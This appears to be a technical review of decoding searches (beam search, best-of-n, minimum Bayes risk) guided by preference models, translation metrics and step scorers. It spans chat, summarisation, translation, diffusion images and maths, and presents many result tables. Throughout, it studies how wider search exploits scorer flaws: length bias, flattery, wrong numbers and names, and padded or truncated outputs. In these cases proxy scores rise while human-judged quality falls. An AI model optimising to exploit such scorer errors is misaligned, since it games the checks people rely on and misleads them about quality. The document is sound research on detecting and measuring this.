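| Llama 2 7B | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

Beam search beat best-of-n in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Many of these gaps are no larger than the sampling error on 805 prompts. The consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single gap, although the comparisons aren't independent because they share prompts and generators. Zephyr alone won only 13.2% of its comparisons, so guidance from a weak model improved much stronger generators.

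Response length accounts for some of the raw gains. For Llama 3 70B with Zephyr, the ordinary win rate rose by 6.3 points, but the length-controlled rate rose by only 3.5. For GPT-3.5, the gain was larger after controlling for length, at 4.1 points compared with 2.0. The beams in these chat tests were small, and no generator ran at several widths with the same guide, so the table shows that modest beams can help but not the width at which they would stop helping.

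### Judges that share the scorer's errors

A held-out judge can miss over-optimisation if it makes the same mistakes as the scorer. Suppose the judge shares a fraction c of the scorer's error. When a search changes average quality by ΔQ and average scorer error by ΔE, the judge records a change of

ΔQ + c·ΔE.

If quality falls by 0.2 and the error grows by 0.8, an independent judge (c = 0) records a loss of 0.2, but a judge with c = 0.5 records a gain of 0.2.

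This makes a reported fall stronger evidence than a reported gain. In the Pythia experiment, GPT-4 shared at least one likely error with the scorer, a preference for length, and still rated the wide-beam summaries lower. Quality probably fell by more than the win rate suggests. The chat gains may be overstated, because Zephyr and Tulu both learned from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by GPT-4, and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo. UltraRM learned partly from the same collection, and Starling's reward model learned from GPT-4's rankings of other answers. These three judges are therefore not independent, even when they agree that a search has helped.

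The judges don't always agree. For Llama 3 8B with Tulu as the guide, best-of-16 raised the average UltraRM score from 2.68 to 3.04 and improved the Starling score too, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 22.9% to 22.4%. That drop is small enough to be noise, but the win rate still doesn't show the clear improvement found in both reward model scores. Length control removes one error that judges share, but only because somebody had already identified it. Finding an unknown shared error takes a judge whose preferences come from a different source, which in practice means people.

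### What human labellers saw

Neither experiment used human raters. Stiennon's team did, but varied the strength of training rather than beam width. They trained summarisers by reinforcement learning against an early version of their preference model, and weakened the penalty for diverging from the starting model so that the summarisers would optimise harder for the preference model's score. Labellers then compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

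With light optimisation against the preference model, the labellers liked the summaries more, as the model predicted. With heavier optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising, but the labellers liked the summaries less. The most heavily optimised summaries were long and oddly phrased, although they still gave the rough gist of the post.

This is the most direct evidence in summarisation that the fall in judged preference is real and not a quirk of model judges. It can't show at what beam width the fall begins, because reinforcement learning and search reach high scores in different ways.

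The labellers themselves somewhat preferred longer summaries. Adjusting for length cut their preference for the team's largest model over the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. A preference model that rewards length is therefore partly reproducing its labels. This is sometimes right, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, but it becomes an error when the model keeps rewarding words that add nothing.

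### Length, copying and flattery

A small length bias makes answers grow slowly as n increases under best-of-n. Suppose a scorer adds 0.02 points per word, summary length has a standard deviation of 15 words, and the rest of the score has a standard deviation of 1 point. If both are normal and independent, the winner is about 8 words longer than average in a pool of 16 and about 14 words longer in a pool of 1,000. A 200-word summary must have some further cause, such as a search that keeps extending a text because each copied token lowers its log-probability very little.

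The syringe summary therefore failed as much on format as on length. Its first 62 words were a usable summary. A rule that ended the text there would have fixed it, but wouldn't help with a summary padded throughout.

Newer preference models may have the opposite problem. Fein and colleagues found some that had over-corrected for length. A wide beam search against one of these could return answers that are too short, and checking only for increases in length would miss this.

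Fein and colleagues also found a bias towards flattery. A search has many more chances to exploit it in chat than in Reddit summaries, where the model rarely has to take a side. But an overall win rate in chat doesn't separate agreement from helpfulness. A direct test would use prompts that contain a mistaken opinion and count how often the returned reply endorses it at each beam width.

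## Translation, images and video: learned metrics against human raters

Machine translation is a good place to compare search results with human judgments, because professional raters have marked errors in machine translations for years and researchers have trained scorers on their ratings. But translation researchers first found problems with wide beams when they were using the generator's own likelihood as the scorer.

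### Likelihood beams and the empty translation

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) varied the beam width for eight language pairs. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. In almost every case, quality fell at larger widths, mainly because wide beams returned shorter translations. Dividing each translation's score by its length improved the best result for five of the eight pairs and moved most peaks to between 30 and 50, but quality still fell at larger widths.

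Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the most likely translation. Adding a token can only lower a text's total log-probability, so the search can safely drop any prefix that scores below the best finished translation. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most likely German translation was empty. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference, compared with 30.3 for a beam of width 10.

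An empty translation consists of a single token, the end marker. If each token of a good 30-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000. The empty translation is more likely than the good one if the model gives the end marker a higher probability than that at the first step. The beam of width 10 missed the most likely translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its output was better because of those misses. Length normalisation prevented the collapse, but exact search still did no better than an ordinary beam of width 10.

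With a wide beam, a system can also copy its source text, as in the summary of the syringe post. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that an English–French system copied the source sentence 2.6% of the time at width 1 and 3.5% at width 20.

### Scorers trained on ratings

A learned translation metric is a network that predicts people's ratings of translations. One such metric, COMET, learned from ratings of single translations rather than choices between two, but a search can use it like a preference model. Some metrics compare a translation with a human reference. Others, called *quality estimation* metrics, need only the source sentence and the translation, so they also work on text that has no reference.

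*Minimum Bayes risk* decoding (MBR) makes reference-based metrics usable on new text too. It generates a pool of complete translations and treats them as stand-in references. Each candidate y gets the score

average over pool members y′ of metric(y, y′),

and the search returns the candidate with the highest average. The winner is the translation most like the rest of the pool, as the metric measures likeness. A pool of 100 requires about 10,000 comparisons.

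Both kinds of reranking select once among finished translations, as best-of-n does.

### Beam search towards a metric

Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, trained value models to predict a translation's final score from a prefix. Their beam search ranked each prefix by

(1 − w) · (log-probability per token) + w · (predicted final score),

where w is the weight of the value model. They compared this with sampling and reranking, and with a tree search that explores possible continuations before it commits to each token.

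Leblond and colleagues used three metrics as targets. BLEU and BERTScore both compare the translation with a human reference, and BERTScore does this using a language model's internal representations of the two texts. The third, multilingual BERTScore, compares the translation with the source sentence instead. They built it as an illustration and don't recommend it as a general measure of translation quality.

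The BLEU value model was inaccurate mainly because it had to judge translations without the human reference. Given the source and an unfinished translation, its average error was 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the source and the finished translation, the error was still 0.111, so looking further ahead wouldn't have solved the problem. When the model was given the reference instead of the source, the error fell to 0.065 with an unfinished translation and 0.002 with a finished one.

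The next table gives English–French results at different computing budgets, measured in model evaluations per token. The value-guided beam keeps k prefixes and considers k continuations of each, which takes k + k² evaluations. This determines the widths in the second column.

| Budget | Beam width | BLEU, value-guided beam | BLEU, tree search | Multilingual BERTScore, value-guided beam | Multilingual BERTScore, sample and rerank |
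|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38.16 | 38.16 | 84.22 | 82.94 |
| 10 | 3 | 39.30 | 38.96 | 85.38 | 85.35 |
| 25 | 5 | 39.25 | 39.12 | 85.69 | 85.82 |
| 50 | 7 | 39.33 | 38.95 | 85.80 | 86.12 |
| 100 | 10 | 39.42 | 38.84 | 85.78 | 86.44 |
| 300 | 17 | 39.36 | 37.70 | 85.79 | 86.90 |

With BLEU as the target, the tree search peaked early and then fell below greedy decoding. The beam search levelled off, possibly because likelihood made up half of its ranking formula (w = 0.5), which kept it close to text the generator would normally produce. In a separate test on BERTScore, a weight of 0.5 raised the score slightly, from 90.74 to 90.84, but ranking by the value model alone lowered it to 76.22, compared with 70.55 for random text. The value model gave no useful guidance once the search left the kind of text it was trained on.

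Sampling and reranking against multilingual BERTScore kept raising the score because the search could compute its target exactly, but the translations did not necessarily keep improving. Human reference translations scored 82.83, below the 84.22 of greedy decoding, so a search that reaches 86.90 has moved further from the human score. Leblond and colleagues observed that the measure encourages word-for-word translation, which helps at first but eventually makes the text less natural.

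Some of the gain carried over to BLEU. With a slightly better generator, tree search against multilingual BERTScore reached 40.31 BLEU, about one point above ordinary beam search. These are all automatic scores, though, and BLEU can be low for a good translation whose wording differs from the reference.

### Reranking against human ratings

Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, did ask people. They generated up to 200 complete translations of each sentence and tried four ways of choosing one:

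- The candidate with the highest score from COMET-QE, the quality estimation version of COMET.
- A *tuned* combination of four quality estimation metrics and the generator's likelihood, with weights chosen to maximise COMET on separate data.
- MBR with COMET.
- Tuned reranking to shorten the list, then MBR.

The baseline was a likelihood beam search of width 5. Raters scored the translations from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the human rating, followed by the COMET score in brackets.

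| Selection | English–German, large model | English–Russian, large model | English–German, small model | English–French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.28 (0.58) | 3.62 (0.54) | 3.68 (0.30) | 3.92 (0.48) |
| COMET-QE alone | 4.19 (0.60) | 3.25 (0.62) | 3.67 (0.41) | 3.63 (0.56) |
| Tuned combination | 4.33 (0.63) | 3.65 (0.64) | 3.90 (0.47) | 4.05 (0.64) |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 (0.64) | 3.66 (0.62) | 3.79 (0.45) | 4.05 (0.61) |
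| Tuned, then MBR | 4.30 (0.64) | 3.72 (0.67) | 3.83 (0.50) | 4.09 (0.66) |

Selecting translations by COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score and lowered the human rating in all four tests, though the human rating fell by only 0.01 for the small German model. COMET is closely related to COMET-QE, so it was a poor held-out measure of whether the translations had improved.

Expert annotators then marked individual errors in the large models' output. For Russian, selection by COMET-QE raised the number of critical errors from 49 to 80. The tuned combination brought them down to 45 and cut major errors from 239 to 141. It probably did better because a bad translation had to score well on several scorers with somewhat different faults, as well as on the likelihood term.

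Human ratings improved mostly with the small models. The tuned combination, MBR and the two together all beat the baseline significantly on both small-model tests, but only one of the six comparisons with large models was significant. A weaker generator leaves more room for selection to help, which could explain the difference. But the small models also translated different texts, and the table can't separate the two explanations.

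### Wrong numbers and wrong names

An average rating can hide a specific kind of error. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for errors that COMET barely penalises. They sampled 100 complete translations of each sentence between English and German, then used MBR to select one with each of several metrics.

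In one example, MBR with COMET selected a translation in which a musician left his band in 1980, although the German sentence gave the year as 1970. Selection by chrF++, which counts matching character sequences and words, kept the correct year. Amrhein and Sennrich noticed that MBR with COMET selected translations with wrong numbers even when most of the pool had the correct one.

They then checked by hand every number that a script had flagged as a mismatch. These are the shares of genuine errors:

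| Metric used for selection | Genuine number errors |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

All four metrics selected from translations by the same generators, so the candidates don't explain the differences. If a metric's score didn't depend on numbers, directly or indirectly, selection would leave the error rate about the same as in the pool, whereas a metric that penalises wrong numbers would lower it.

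The translations showed a similar weakness with people's names. In agreement with the names in the human reference, English-to-German translations selected with chrF++ scored 62.4%, and those selected with the 2020 version of COMET scored 54.2%. Ordinary beam search, guided by likelihood, scored 70.0%. Part of beam search's lead is due to the other translations being selected from random samples, which contain more mistakes than beam search outputs.

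Training COMET on artificial examples of these errors helped only partly. The name score rose from 54.2% to 60.5%, still below chrF++.

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) inserted errors into human references and measured how eight widely used metrics responded. The more recent learned metrics were generally more robust than earlier ones, but none detected wrong names. Those errors changed which system came out ahead in up to 8 of 36 pairwise comparisons. The experiment altered references, not translations, but a similar problem arises in MBR, where a candidate with a wrong name serves as a reference for the others.

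### When a second metric confirms the gain

One precaution is to select translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested this with 128 complete translations per sentence from Google's language model Gemini 1.0 Pro. This table gives averages across 14 language pairs. MetricX, another learned metric, counts errors, so lower scores are better. Higher scores are better for the other three metrics.

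| Selection | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| MBR with COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Each metric's best score was for the translations it had selected. The evidence from other metrics was mixed. Selection by MetricX raised XCOMET-XXL by 3.2 points but lowered chrF by 6.9 points and also lowered COMET22.

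Confirmation by a second metric may mean little. Suppose two metrics' scores for the candidates are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If selection raises the first metric by g standard deviations, it raises the second by ρg on average. When the best of 100 candidates is selected, g is 2.51, so a correlation of 0.4 produces a gain of 1.0 standard deviation on the second metric. Either real quality or shared mistakes can produce that gain, as with the chat judges.

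Kovacs and colleagues had human raters mark errors in translations of 400 text segments for each of six language pairs. The same rater judged every version of a given segment. In their ratings, selection by a single metric did no better than greedy decoding, despite its large gains on related metrics. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding may have favoured fluent but inaccurate translations.

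An ensemble did better by ranking the 128 candidates on each of several metrics and returning the one with the best average rank. Human raters found significantly fewer or less serious errors in its choices than in greedy translations. The ensemble that human raters scored best included simple overlap measures as well as learned metrics, so an error shared by the learned metrics had less influence on the choice.

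These findings conflict with three earlier studies, cited by Kovacs and colleagues, in which people preferred the output of MBR or quality estimation to greedy decoding. The strength of the generator could explain some of the disagreement, as it could in the results of Fernandes and colleagues. I take the 2024 human result as strong evidence that gains on automatic metrics can be illusory, but not that single-metric reranking never helps.

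### What the WMT rankings can settle

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks competing systems with automatic metrics and then with human raters. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank with quality estimation or MBR, and said that the official human ranking would replace it. Professional annotators then judged the translations (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

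That warning identifies a likely bias but doesn't measure how far the reranking systems fell in the human ranking. Even a large drop wouldn't isolate the effect of reranking, because the systems also differ in their generators and training. Kovacs and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they kept the generator fixed and changed only how they chose its output.

Human reference translations are no longer a reliable upper limit on quality. Kim and colleagues report that the references did not rank first in any of the 2024 WMT campaigns that used detailed error annotation, and that annotators marked errors in 19% to 87% of reference segments. A metric that rewards closeness to the reference can therefore penalise a translation for improving on it.

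A metric can also rank whole systems well but guide search poorly. Lavie and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that large language models ranked systems well, but that older reference-based metrics did better on individual segments. Averaging over a whole test set cancels many errors in single scores. Search compares candidates for one sentence, so those errors remain, and it has no human reference.

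Some entrants now compare candidates directly. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that generates candidates one after another and then holds a round-robin vote between them. The paper reports much higher correlation with human judgement than with standard reranking.

WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate all of that year's systems, except perhaps obvious outliers, without using automatic scores to drop the weaker ones. That would stop a metric's bias from determining which systems people evaluate.

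### Beams over denoising steps

An image generator of the *diffusion* type starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, until a picture remains. It has no sentence to extend, but a half-denoised picture can serve as a prefix. If x₀ is the clean picture and ε is random noise, the noisy version at step t is

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where a_t rises from near 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. The network estimates the noise as ε̂, and solving for x₀ gives a preview of the finished picture:

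x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t.

In beam search, each of the b prefixes is then a noisy picture, and its m continuations differ in the small amount of fresh noise that the search adds at that step. The scorer ranks the candidates by their previews. Without fresh noise, denoising is deterministic and each picture has only one continuation, so the search can only choose between starting points, as in best-of-n.

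The preview covers the whole canvas, so an image scorer never receives only part of a picture. Early previews are blurred, however, because x̂₀ estimates the average of all the clean pictures that the noisy one could become. If a pixel is equally likely to end up black (0) or white (1), the preview shows it as grey (0.5), a value it won't have in the finished picture. A preference model trained on finished pictures may score these blurred previews badly.

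The search can sharpen the preview by running a few extra denoising steps before it scores each candidate. With 50 steps, b = 4 and m = 4, the basic search needs about 800 network evaluations, as many as best-of-16. Six extra evaluations per candidate bring the total to about 5,600. The procedure is the same for video, except that each candidate is a whole sequence of frames.

Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) developed this search, including the extra look-ahead, for video in *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search*. They found that many existing measures of video quality didn't reliably agree with judgements by people or by vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. They combined several measures, weighted to match these judgements better. Searching with the combined score improved human assessments as well as the score itself.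 As in translation, the results depended on the choice of scorer as well as the strength of the search.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers for still images. Selecting pictures for attractiveness could weaken their match to the prompt, and selecting for that match could make them less attractive. In the earlier calculation's terms, ρ was negative, so stronger selection on one scorer would lower the other's score further. Many attractive pictures leave out something the prompt asked for, and a scorer that never sees the prompt can't penalise the omission.

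## Mathematical reasoning: step scorers against correct answers

Researchers can check solutions to mathematics problems against known answers, which makes it easier to see whether extra search improves the solutions or only their scores.

Step scorers estimate whether a solution is sound or likely to succeed, whereas preference models estimate whether people would prefer it. If accuracy falls as the beam widens, that is good evidence that search can exploit a learned scorer, but we can't infer from it at what beam width the same would happen with a preference model.

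Several of the papers use "beam width" for the number of continuations per prefix. Here that number is still m, and b is the number of prefixes the search keeps.

### Gains on hard problems, losses on easy ones

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test, reported in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* as the generator and tested it on 500 problems from MATH.

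They first tried a process reward model trained on PRM800K, a public set of human step labels for solutions written by GPT-4. Even best-of-n exploited it easily. They suspected that PaLM 2's solutions were too different from GPT-4's, so they trained a replacement on PaLM 2's solutions. PaLM 2 completed the solution from each step, and they labelled the step using the results. They also call this scorer a process reward model, but it is a value model because it predicts the chance of success from a partial solution.

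At the end, the search added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer and returned the answer with the largest total. Best-of-n chose its answer the same way, so the methods differed mainly in pruning.

To compare problems of different difficulty, the researchers sorted them into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. They fixed m at 4 and used pools of 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates, so the beam width grew from 1 to 64 while each round still kept one candidate in four.

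On the two easiest groups of problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. Beam search consistently beat best-of-n on the next two groups, and neither method made much progress on the hardest group. Across all the problems and search settings, beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets but often worse at large ones.

Some solutions found by search ended with repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long. Correct solutions to competition problems rarely look like either, which supports the explanation that the search was exploiting the scorer.

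Snell and colleagues also tested a search that wrote up to three further steps before scoring each candidate. It generally did worse than the other methods with the same amount of computation, which they take as another sign that search was exploiting the scorer. But looking three steps ahead left enough computation for only a quarter as many candidates, so the poor results don't necessarily mean that this search exploited the scorer more.

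Choosing the search method by problem difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 generations instead of 64. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

### Why easy problems decline first

The same scorer can help on one problem and do harm on another. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a wrong solution that the scorer ranks above everything else. Otherwise, the scorer always ranks correct solutions above wrong ones. If each candidate has a probability p of being correct, one selection from n candidates succeeds with probability

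0.999^n − (0.999 − p)^n.

This is the chance that the pool contains no badly overrated candidate, minus the chance that it contains no correct one either.

| Pool size n | Easy problem, p = 90% | Hard problem, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 18.5% |
| 16 | 98.4% | 55.1% |
| 64 | 93.8% | 90.3% |
| 256 | 77.4% | 77.4% |

Accuracy on the easy problem is already near its limit with 4 candidates, so a larger pool mostly adds chances for the scorer to make its mistake. At n = 256, the search does worse than a single unguided attempt. The hard problem still gains at n = 64 because the generator needs many attempts to write a correct solution. If the scorer made this mistake only once in 10,000 candidates, accuracy on both problems would reach about 97% at n = 256.

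Pruning can make one such mistake more damaging. Suppose m = 4 and all the continuations of an overrated prefix inherit its inflated score. Its descendants take 4 places in the next round, then 16, then 64, so after three rounds a beam of width 64 contains nothing else. An overrated prefix can't spread this way in best-of-n, because the generator writes each solution independently.

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse the simpler case in which the scorer's errors include independent normal noise. They call a prefix *viable* if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer; any other prefix is a dead end.

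In the earlier pool with Δ/σ = 1, the one correct candidate among 16 ranked first 26% of the time. If those candidates were prefixes and the search kept the top four, the viable one would survive 61% of the time. Joo and Klabjan conclude that a wider beam reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A larger pool is more likely to include a viable prefix, but it also includes more dead ends that might score high by luck.

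This calculation assumes independent errors, so it doesn't cover an overrated prefix whose descendants fill the beam.

### Different generators and scorers

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, ran similar searches with many more models. They used generators from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and seven process reward models. They tested on MATH-500, the same 500-problem set, and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder high-school competition. Most budgets ranged from 4 to 256, with m = 4.

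They grouped problems by the generator's actual success rate instead of splitting them into equal fifths. Qwen2.5-72B solves 76.2% of the MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time, so most of its fifths would have contained only easy problems. In their grouping, a problem is easy if the generator solves it at least half the time and hard if it succeeds less than a tenth of the time. The best methods on MATH-500 were:

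| Generator size | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion | Best-of-n | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | Independent searches | Independent searches | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Best-of-n | Best-of-n | Best-of-n |

"Independent searches" means dividing the budget among n/4 separate trees, so one tree's candidates can't push out another's. In the table, beam search does best on hard problems for generators up to 32 billion parameters, which broadly agrees with the PaLM 2 results. The 72-billion-parameter generator doesn't follow this pattern, even on problems that are hard for it. Liu and colleagues suggest a stronger generator doesn't need a scorer to choose each step. Alternatively, the scorers may be worse at detecting a strong generator's mistakes.

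The choice of scorer mattered too. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, searches guided by the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math scorers improved substantially as the budget grew. Searches guided by Math-Shepherd and the two RLHFlow scorers did poorly, sometimes worse than *majority voting*, which returns the most common final answer and uses no scorer. With these weaker scorers, best-of-n usually did better than beam search, where a poor scorer can do harm at every step. Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between the solutions the scorers were trained on and those they had to score.

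Dalal and colleagues also used Math-Shepherd as the scorer in their experiment, where it raised accuracy at beam widths up to 4. The two findings are compatible because Dalal's team compared narrow beams with a single unselected answer, a much weaker baseline than a majority vote over many answers.

Across the scorers, search accuracy on MATH rose with the scorer's measured ability to judge steps. The fitted curve was

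accuracy = 7.66 log(X) + 44.31,

where X is the scorer's result on a test of that ability. If the logarithm is natural, doubling X adds 5.3 points. This is a correlation across a few scorers that also differ in size and training data, so it can't show how much a given improvement to one scorer would help.

### Short solutions and the final choice

One comparison suggests that a scorer's preference for short solutions might come from the length of the solutions it was trained on. The two RLHFlow scorers started from the same language model but trained on solutions from different generators, averaging 237 tokens in one set and 333 in the other. With the same generator and budget, searches guided by the scorer trained on longer solutions used nearly twice as many tokens. In one traced example, the scorer trained on shorter solutions gave high scores to short responses and led the search to a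 wrong answer.

The length difference could explain some of PaLM 2's one-step and two-step solutions, but this is uncertain because the scorer in those searches was trained on PaLM 2's own output and so didn't have the same mismatch.

Liu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the final answer. With Skywork-PRM-7B on MATH-500, returning the single highest-scoring solution was 83.0% to 85.8% accurate, depending on how they combined the step scores. Majority voting, which ignores the scores, was slightly more accurate at 86.8%, and adding up the scores for each distinct answer gave 86.6% to 87.0%.

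With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, every method scored between 87.4% and 87.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's cleaner training data, from which a language model had removed wrong steps labelled as correct. When a scorer's highest scores are reliable, it matters less whether the final choice uses the highest score or a vote.

### Beam search against best-of-n on newer models

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* compares search methods on what it calls 23 problems. These are whole test sets, including GSM8K and AIME, so the experiment is much larger than the number suggests and less likely to miss a modest gain. It pairs the generator Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a process reward model from the same family. These are the averages across the 23 sets:

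| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Search with b = 1, m = 6 | 71.6% | 56 |
| Search with b = 1, m = 20 | 71.2% | 187 |
| Search with b = 4, m = 6 | 71.8% | 202 |

Beam search with b = 4 generated about 2.5 times as many tokens as best-of-8 and scored 0.9 points lower, though the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). With b = 1, increasing m from 6 to 20 more than tripled the generated tokens and slightly lowered accuracy.

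The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scorer is least reliable in the early rounds, when pruning can remove an entire approach to the problem. The paper describes reliability as falling with reasoning depth, which could give the opposite impression.

The correlations were also lower on test sets that differed from GSM8K and MATH, where the scorer's training problems came from. This fits the poor results Liu and colleagues found with mismatched scorers.

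The average gives a test with 30 questions the same weight as one with more than a thousand. Beam search solved 9 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when it ranked prefixes by their accumulated score, but only 5, the same as best-of-8, when it ranked them by the latest score alone. The gain of four problems is weak evidence that search helps on hard questions, because it disappeared after a small change to the ranking rule.

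Joo and Klabjan tested two smaller generators at matched budgets. They used a scorer with 1.5 billion parameters and fixed m at 4, so pools of 16 and 64 correspond to widths of 4 and 16. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from best-of-n and from ordinary beam search guided by the scorer:

| Generator | Test set | Best-of-16 | Beam, n = 16 | Best-of-64 | Beam, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
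| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GSM8K | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 91.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
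| Phi-3.5-mini | AIME 2025 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Widening the beam raised accuracy in all eight rows. At the smaller budget, beam search trailed best-of-n in six rows, tied in one and led in one. At the larger budget, it led in all four rows with Phi but in none with Qwen. This is the opposite of the PaLM 2 pattern, in which beam search did best at small budgets.

The AIME results are averages of three runs on 30 problems, so one extra correct solution adds 1.1 points. The larger changes on GSM8K and MATH-500 are less likely to be noise. GSM8K is easy for both generators, but widening the beam didn't lower their accuracy on it, so the decline seen earlier on easy problems doesn't always occur.

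Joo and Klabjan tested pools of at most 64, so they could have missed a decline at larger sizes. Accuracy on the easiest questions could also have fallen without lowering the whole-set average, if harder ones improved more. The generators and scorers were different too, and Liu's results suggest this can reverse the ranking of the methods.

Joo and Klabjan also made the scorer worse by adding normally distributed noise to its step scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered beam search's accuracy by 12.7% of its noise-free value, and a standard deviation of 3 lowered it by 16.9%. Slight noise appeared to help, but only by two problems. The paper gives the noise-free accuracy as 76% in one place and 71% in another, so the general decline in accuracy is more trustworthy than its exact size.

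### Rare wrong answers in larger pools

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied how selection changes as the number of complete solutions grows. They sampled up to 32 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing by reward model was less accurate than majority voting on easy problems but more accurate on hard ones.

Voting rarely fails when most of the solutions agree on the right answer, but picking the solution with the highest reward-model score can still select a wrong one that the model badly overrates. On a hard problem, the right answer may appear only once or twice, so it loses the vote but can still get the highest score.

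As the number of solutions grew, the chosen answer switched from correct to wrong more often, and the reward models caused more of these switches than voting did. To measure the net harm, we would also need the number of switches from wrong to correct. Coverage kept rising after accuracy levelled off at a small number of samples, so the extra correct solutions added little accuracy.

Li and colleagues interpret this as a decline in the scorer's ability to tell correct candidates from wrong ones. Accuracy can also level off when that ability stays the same. In the example with one correct candidate among 16, the scorer ranks the correct candidate above any given wrong one 76% of the time, but above all 15 only 26% of the time.

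Li and colleagues found that the highest-scoring wrong answer to a problem usually appeared fewer than five times, while common wrong answers rarely got the top score. They argue that the reward models judge such unusual answers badly because they saw few of them in training.

Part of this pattern follows from counting alone. If 28 of 32 solutions are correct, no wrong answer can appear more than four times, however well the scorer works. A fairer test would compare the highest-scoring wrong solution with a randomly chosen wrong solution to the same problem. If the highest-scoring one had a rare answer much more often than the random one, that would be good evidence that the scorer overrates unusual answers.

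Raising the sampling temperature, which makes samples more varied, also made best-of-n less accurate. Coverage stayed steady except at high temperatures, so the generator was still producing correct solutions, but the reward model selected them less often.

### Long reasoning traces

Many newer generators produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. As the beam widened, accuracy fell for most of the models and did not improve for any of the others.

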